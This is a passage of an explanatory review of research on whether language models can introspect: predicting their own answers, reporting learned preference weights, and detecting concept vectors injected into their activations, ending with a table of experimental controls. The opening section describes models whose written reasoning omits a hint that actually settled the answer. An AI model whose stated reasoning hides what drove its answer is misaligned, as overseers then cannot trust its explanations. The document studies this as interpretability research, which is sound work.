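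- They paraphrased the text. If the answer changes although the meaning has not, the model may have relied on the exact wording in a way that a reader would not notice.

The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. An unchanged answer could mean that the model did not use the reasoning, or that it detected the mistake and corrected it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step changes the likely outcome. The small model Qwen3-1.7B usually wrote at least one step that made a lasting difference when it had no hint, but usually wrote none when given a hint. The hint therefore seems to have largely settled the answer in advance. This means an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the reasoning in some cases and make the reasoning unnecessary in others. Reading the text is a poor way to tell which happened, and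 even models trained to judge which steps mattered scored far below the best score the data allowed.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model that writes "the professor says B, so I will choose B" may be correct about what influenced it. But anyone who read the prompt and saw the answer could have guessed the same. To show that a model knows something about itself that others do not, researchers need to compare its explanations with those of outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson did for people.

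Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second language model as the observer. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their response would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they were about as accurate as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on 30,000 examples of that model's behaviour. The table shows their accuracy on new sets of prompts.

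| Model whose answers they predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage does not come from one model being more capable. A shortage of training examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

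The models might have memorised facts about how they usually behave. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training data. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a fixed memory of its earlier habits, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

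The most likely remaining explanation is that the model simulates its own answer. Asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". People can do something similar by silently answering a question to find out what they would say. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character, since they could hardly compose a whole story before producing their first word. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation gives a model privileged access, but simulation does not require a second-order representation of the process behind the answer.

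The advantage also disappeared on the question most similar to the hint test, which was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Another problem is that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways. A woman may predict her sister's order in a restaurant by thinking about what she would order herself, and she will do better the more alike they are. In the same way, a model may predict itself best because it is most similar to itself, without having any special access to its own processes.

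Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity in a study of 21 models with public weights. They measured each model's preference between two nearly identical sentences in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer over the other.

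They then calculated how well each model's answers matched the probabilities of every model, including its own. Some of the models were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities and 0.10 with those of an unrelated model. If the answers also have a correlation of 0.20 with its near-twin's probabilities, the similarity between the two models is enough to explain the result without self-knowledge.

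Song and colleagues found that a model's answers tended to match another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were similar, but the match was no closer than similarity would predict when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. They found the same result in a second experiment, where models chose between two words to continue a text, including nonsense texts with no correct continuation. Most models had judged the grammar accurately, so they didn't fail to show privileged access simply because they misunderstood the questions.

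Similarity between models is therefore enough to explain any apparent self-knowledge in this study. The models might still have some privileged access that the study did not elicit. Unlike the models that Binder and colleagues tested, they were not trained to describe themselves. The questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model could answer them from what it had learned about grammar, even if it could report its own probabilities when asked. A stronger test would combine the two designs by training a model to predict itself and comparing it with a near-twin trained on the same examples.

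A model can also get the right answer from the input alone. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences labeled using the models' own activations, and found that the models could predict the labels of new sentences. When Singh and colleagues repeated this, a simple classifier given only the word vectors entering the first layer did as well as the models or better. With arbitrary labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

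### Reporting preferences learned from examples

The studies described so far test whether models know what they will answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how they make a choice. They used the method of fitted weights that Morris and colleagues had used with people.

Researchers invented 100 decision-makers and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. For example, Macbeth, shopping for a condo, might strongly prefer low ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. The models then made new choices for the characters, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

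| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random, and the original models' poor reports confirm this. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they made those choices in different conversations.

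The further training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less convincing evidence of self-knowledge, because the models chose by their own ideas of what each character would like, and an observer with common sense might have guessed many of those weights.

Even for the random weights, the models may have been reporting stored facts. While learning to choose condos with low ceilings for Macbeth, a model might also have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then report that preference without examining how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have given the models a tendency to report the weights accurately without introspection.

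Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was using to choose. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports. A model can therefore learn to make these choices before it can describe them.

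The researchers then taught the early and late versions new characters and estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They measured the overlap between the two tasks on a scale where 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate models to recover the same share of the training's effect.

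This is evidence that the model's choices and its accurate reports partly depend on the same internal information, and it makes it less likely that the model learned to choose and to describe its choices separately. But the shared information could be a stored fact about the character that the model uses for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues define introspection as an accurate report caused by the process it describes, and a report based on such a fact might qualify. It would not meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, because the model could use the fact without representing that it was doing so. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score for a particular model is only weak evidence that its reports are wrong.

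## Testing whether a language model detects its own internal states

A model that reports its preferences accurately may only be repeating a stored fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating an internal state and asking the model about it straight away. The model cannot have learned about that state in training, and nothing in the text reveals it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used concept injection to run such tests on Anthropic's Claude models.

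### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true. Models often fail this one, for example by claiming knowledge they lack.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to.
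- **Internality.** The state does not influence the description through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread could discover this by rereading its own output, as anyone else could.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state before or while it reports it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates activity that makes it likely to say "love". The model begins with a natural opening, "I am thinking about", and then says "love". The answer is accurate, but the model may have represented only love, and nothing about its own thinking. In 2025, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett described a related problem, "causal bypassing", in which an intervention causes a correct report without acting through the state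 being reported.

Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection with the word "yes". He accepts that a "yes" is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

### The injection procedure

1. Make the vector. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and save the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before its reply. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder mostly represents what is particular to bread.
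2. Explain the experiment. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Inject the concept. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the reply.
4. Ask the question: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
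5. Run control trials with the same prompt and no injection.
6. Score the replies. Lindsey had another Claude model do this. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. It also had to make the claim before mentioning the concept, because otherwise the model might have noticed its own odd choice of words.

Lindsey tested 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best, with the layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Because Lindsey selected the best settings, the 20% somewhat overstates the model's typical performance. The model never claimed to detect a thought on a control trial.

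Claude usually denied noticing weak injections, while strong ones took over its replies or made them incoherent. When Lindsey injected "ocean", Claude once denied detecting an injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. The injection had affected Claude's wording without Claude reporting it, just as a hidden arrow can change how quickly a person responds without the person noticing it.

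Even a successful reply may be partly confabulated. Claude often said that a thought felt intrusive or artificial, but Lindsey treats only the detection and naming of the injected concept as verified. The results also depend on the prompt. When he asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

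### Accepting a forced word

In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident.

He repeated this with the bread vector added to Claude's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word. Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. A vector for some other word had less effect. Adding the matching vector after the forced word, while Claude read the follow-up question, did not have this effect.

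Claude's judgment therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, not only on whether the word suited the text. The experiment resembles studies of choice blindness, except that Lindsey altered the apparent intention as well as the choice.

The experiment is weaker evidence of metacognition because earlier activations related to bread could make "bread" seem like a natural continuation, and a mechanism that checked only for a good fit would then accept it. The experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, where injection was less effective in the detection test, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

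### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude Opus. They measured how much an injection raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO". At their most effective setting, the increase was 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999.

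A researcher who compared only injected and control trials would have given the model a detection score of 97% at that setting, after correcting for its usual preference for "NO". The answers to the second set of questions show that this score did not come from introspection. Lindsey had run the same kind of check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so this objection does not apply to his result.

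A better task for small models avoids yes-or-no questions, so a bias towards "yes" can't affect the result. Hahami and colleagues altered the activations for one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one it was, much like the nine-sentence test of OLMo 3. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second task, they altered two sentences by different amounts and asked which had been altered more strongly. Llama's accuracy reached 83%, and swapping the strengths between the two sentences ruled out a preference for one position. Both abilities disappeared when they altered the activations in later layers.

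Llama's answers depended on where and how strongly the researchers had changed its activations. But the researchers told Llama in the question that there was a change, so these results do not show that it can detect one unprompted. In a version of the test with five sentences, every attention head in the layer just after the change shifted its attention most towards the altered sentence, so Llama may simply have named the sentence that drew the most attention.

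### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
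| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates count only coherent replies, so the share of all trials with a detection was lower. The false-alarm figures come from small samples. A model that raised false alarms nearly 10% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 30 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models named the wrong concept, they mostly gave common, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If a model had partial access to the concept, its mistakes should often be close in meaning, such as "cake" for bread.

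The correct names have a simpler explanation, because a model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread. Three further experiments support this:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before. It mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
- Qwen usually produced wrong names about 12 words into its reply, but correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one condition. Continued steering seems to have needed time to overcome the default guess.
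- The researchers put the concept word in the model's mouth before asking the question. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4.

These findings weaken the case for Lindsey's requirement that a model name the concept. Naming it correctly shows that the injection influenced the reply, but the model's claim that it detected something is better evidence of introspection.

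Some of the detection claims are doubtful too. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than that, so errors like these could explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

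An injected concept may also leave a trace that the model does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The stored activations still carried information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can persist without being available for introspection. Similarly, a property can be decodable from a system's activity even if the system does not use it.

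Pearson-Vogel and colleagues score detection as

accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" answers with an injection + share of "no" answers without one)

A model that always answers "yes" to questions about injected thoughts appears to catch every injection but scores only 50%. With suitable prompts, the tested model scored above 50%. Telling it in the prompt how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

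### Gates that hold back a "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They first tested whether some concept vectors simply point towards "yes". Suppose u is the direction that promotes "yes". Injecting a vector v would then push the answer by an amount proportional to

v · u

and injecting −v would push it equally far the other way. At most one of the two could produce a "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought, so a single "yes" direction cannot be the whole explanation.

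They then used transcoder features to trace the computation. Certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection, and strong injections tend to reduce their activity. Hundreds of thousands of features just after the injection, which they call evidence carriers, cause this reduction, each with only a small effect. Different concepts activate different carriers, which act on many of the same gates.

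The interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the activity they had shown during an injection, but in a run without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. To test naming, they supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model complete the sentence. Resetting the gates then lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour.

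This mechanism seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. The original Gemma model answered that it detected a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, accurate detection appeared only after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one over the other. Shuffling the labels that marked the better answer removed the benefit. The same stage of training may also hide some of the ability. Suppressing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

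### Separate heads for whether and where

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, but Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that small groups of heads mattered a great deal. The difference probably comes from the task. Macar and colleagues injected the concept up to the point where the model answered, whereas Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier token, so attention had to carry the information forward.

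Their models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, received ten labelled tokens and had to give the label of the altered one or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the models could not use their own output as a clue and the researchers did not need a second model as a judge.

On average, the three models located between 44% and 66% of the changes. The experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test, so these figures are probably too high for concepts in general. False alarms were also a problem for some models. In one condition, with the labels shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the unaltered trials.

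Two kinds of head produced the answer. Thirty-two "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with one position altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different position altered. The model named the position from the router heads' run on about 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on 3 to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to normal during an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

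### Labels that the text gives away

Injection guarantees that the answer is not in the prompt, but the labelling test by Li Ji-An and colleagues does not. Their test works like biofeedback, in which a person watches a reading from her own body and learns to control it. The model reads sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you loved her or hated her, and predicts labels that the researchers calculated from its activations.

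Singh and colleagues showed with their classifier that the label can be predicted from the sentence alone. If the label follows a direction that separates kind actions from cruel ones, a model can get it right by judging the action instead of detecting its own activations. They removed this clue by shuffling the kind and cruel labels before fitting the direction. The new direction was still a definite property of the activations, but the models could hardly predict labels based on it.

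Failing the shuffled test may not show that the models lack access to their activations, because learning an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a limited set of examples would be difficult even for a model with that access. The original test cannot show that they have access, because a model can pass it just by reading the sentence.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had asked models to predict which of two conflicting beliefs was stronger in their own activations. For example, a model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France and then read a prompt claiming that it is Rome. A classifier given only the word vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting claim, did as well as the models or better.

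### Unusual prompts and injected thoughts

Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test requires access to internal states but question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on every trial where the researcher had altered the activations, and on no others. A model that could detect only unusual states would therefore give the same answers as one that could detect interventions.

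To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injected thought in this condition too.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because the models could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there was nothing, and neither answer describes a prompt that declares an obsession. When the researchers added "a manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama still did little better than chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed as well. This is good evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track changes to their activations.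 The researchers could not alter the activations of Lindsey's Claude models, so the result may not apply to them.

### A rule that reacts to a threshold

Passing the three-way test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who require a second-order representation, because a much simpler mechanism can produce correct reports. Suppose the residual stream at some layer usually has a length of about 100, and an injection increases it to 150. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds 120. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would monitor its state only in the way a fuse monitors a current, by responding when a quantity exceeds a threshold.

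Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every transformer uses its internal values, but the researchers want evidence that a model also obtains descriptions of them and acts on those descriptions.

Experiments can rule out the simplest version of the threshold rule, in which only a vector's length matters. Under that rule, a random vector would be as easy to detect as a concept vector of the same length. But Zou and colleagues' models located random vectors less often than they would have by guessing. In Lindsey's study, random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he normally used. Even then, Claude detected only nine in 100. OLMo 3 did much better. Half of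 the vectors in the nine-sentence test were random, and OLMo 3 located so many changes that it must have located most of the random ones. Those vectors were very long, so a large enough disturbance may be noticeable in any direction.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. Both kinds changed the signals reaching the gate heads by similar amounts, but the heads' attention was better aligned with the changes from the well-located concepts. This again suggests that the models respond to more than the size of a change.

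A more complicated rule could explain all of these results, because thousands of weak detectors that together switch off a default "no" are arguably just an elaborate threshold. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. Lindsey's criteria require only that the report depends on the internal state, does not rely on earlier output, and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

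The best reply to the gaslight experiment is that a person can know a thought is out of place without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. A model that mistakes a strange prompt for an injection may therefore still be monitoring its own states.

The reply does not meet the demand for a second-order representation, though, because a good anomaly detector can satisfy the definition it uses. The gates in Gemma are the most promising candidates for such a representation. Changing them can alter the model's report while leaving much of its ability to name the concept intact, and Singh and colleagues regard this separation as the sign to look for. But many gates are also active in ordinary text just before someone answers no to a question, so they may represent "the answer is no" rather than "my current state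 is normal".

Researchers could test this by checking whether the model uses the gates for anything besides yes-or-no answers. Suppose an injection corrupts an intermediate step in a calculation, and the model becomes less confident in its result. If restoring the gates also restored its confidence, the gates would be tracking something about the reliability of the model's processing. If they affected only yes-or-no answers, the simpler interpretation would be more likely.

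### Training a model to report its states

Researchers can train models to do much better on these tests. According to Macar and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts not used in the training. High accuracy does not show that the model represents its own state, because training on labelled injections rewards the use of any signal that accompanies an injection. Rivera and Africa also found that successive layers turned the injected vectors towards one shared direction, as one might expect of a specialised detector.

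A useful check is whether the skill transfers to a different task. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences the researchers had altered with an injection. The average accuracy of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The researchers then asked it which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task they had not trained it on.

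| Training of the smallest model | Locating the change (chance 10%) | Comparing strengths (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Random noise vectors | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| Concept vectors | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| Concept vectors, also naming the concept | 55.5% | 52.2% |

Training raised the model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%, which Hahami and colleagues interpret as evidence of a general ability, but 52.2% is still close to chance. The original 30.2% suggests that the model usually chose the weaker injection, so training may mainly have removed a consistent error. Better evidence comes from the most favourable combination of layer and strengths, where the trained model reached 100% and the untrained one never exceeded 49.9%. The skill seems to transfer under some conditions but fail under many others.

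Training on random noise helped very little. If the task had taught a general sensitivity to disturbances, training on noise might have worked about as well as training on concepts. The researchers suggest that the model adapted too closely to the particular noise used in training. Whatever the reason, what a model learns seems to depend heavily on the kind of change it is trained on.

Training can also reveal an ability that a model already has. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without producing false alarms. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the rest of the model must already have been able to distinguish the two cases. The vector probably made the model more likely to report an injection. This is strong evidence that the detector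 existed before training, though not that it represents the model's own states.

Training on behaviour alone, as Atkinson and colleagues did in their study of invented characters, avoids rewarding a detector for its reports. By the time accurate reports emerged, the model depended on information about the characters' preferences from five or six layers earlier than before. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a smaller model, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained all 40. They suggest that a model can report what it has learned only if the information is available in early enough layers for its existing machinery for describing things to use it.

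### Controls for an introspection test

A researcher should decide which claim she wants to make before choosing the controls, because each one rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it establishes if the model passes |
|---|---|
| Run the same prompt without an injection, at least 100 times | The report depends on whether there was an injection |
| Inject the concept and ask unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | The injection does not simply make "yes" more likely |
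| Ask whether another model received a thought, or whether this one has hands | The claim is specific to the model's own state |
| Ask which of several positions changed, and move the change between them | The model has information about the change that a preference for "yes" or for one position cannot explain |
| Score only the first token of the answer | The model did not work out the answer from its own output |
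| Give the same text to a classifier or another model | If the outsider does worse, the model has information that the outsider could not get from the text |
| Inject random vectors of the same size | If the model detects only concepts, it responds to more than the size of the change. If it detects both, it is sensitive to a wider range of disturbances |
| Evoke the concept through the prompt, and offer "the text was manipulated" as an answer | The report distinguishes a change to the activations from an unusual prompt |
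| Stop the injection before the reply, and check whether wrong names are related to the concept | The model has some access to the content of the state, beyond being steered towards a word |
| After training, test new concepts, new kinds of change and a new task | The model learned more than a detector for its training examples |
| Alter the suspected monitoring mechanism and leave the concept in place | If the report changes but the model can still use the concept, the monitoring is at least partly separate from ordinary processing, which is the best available evidence of a second-order representation |
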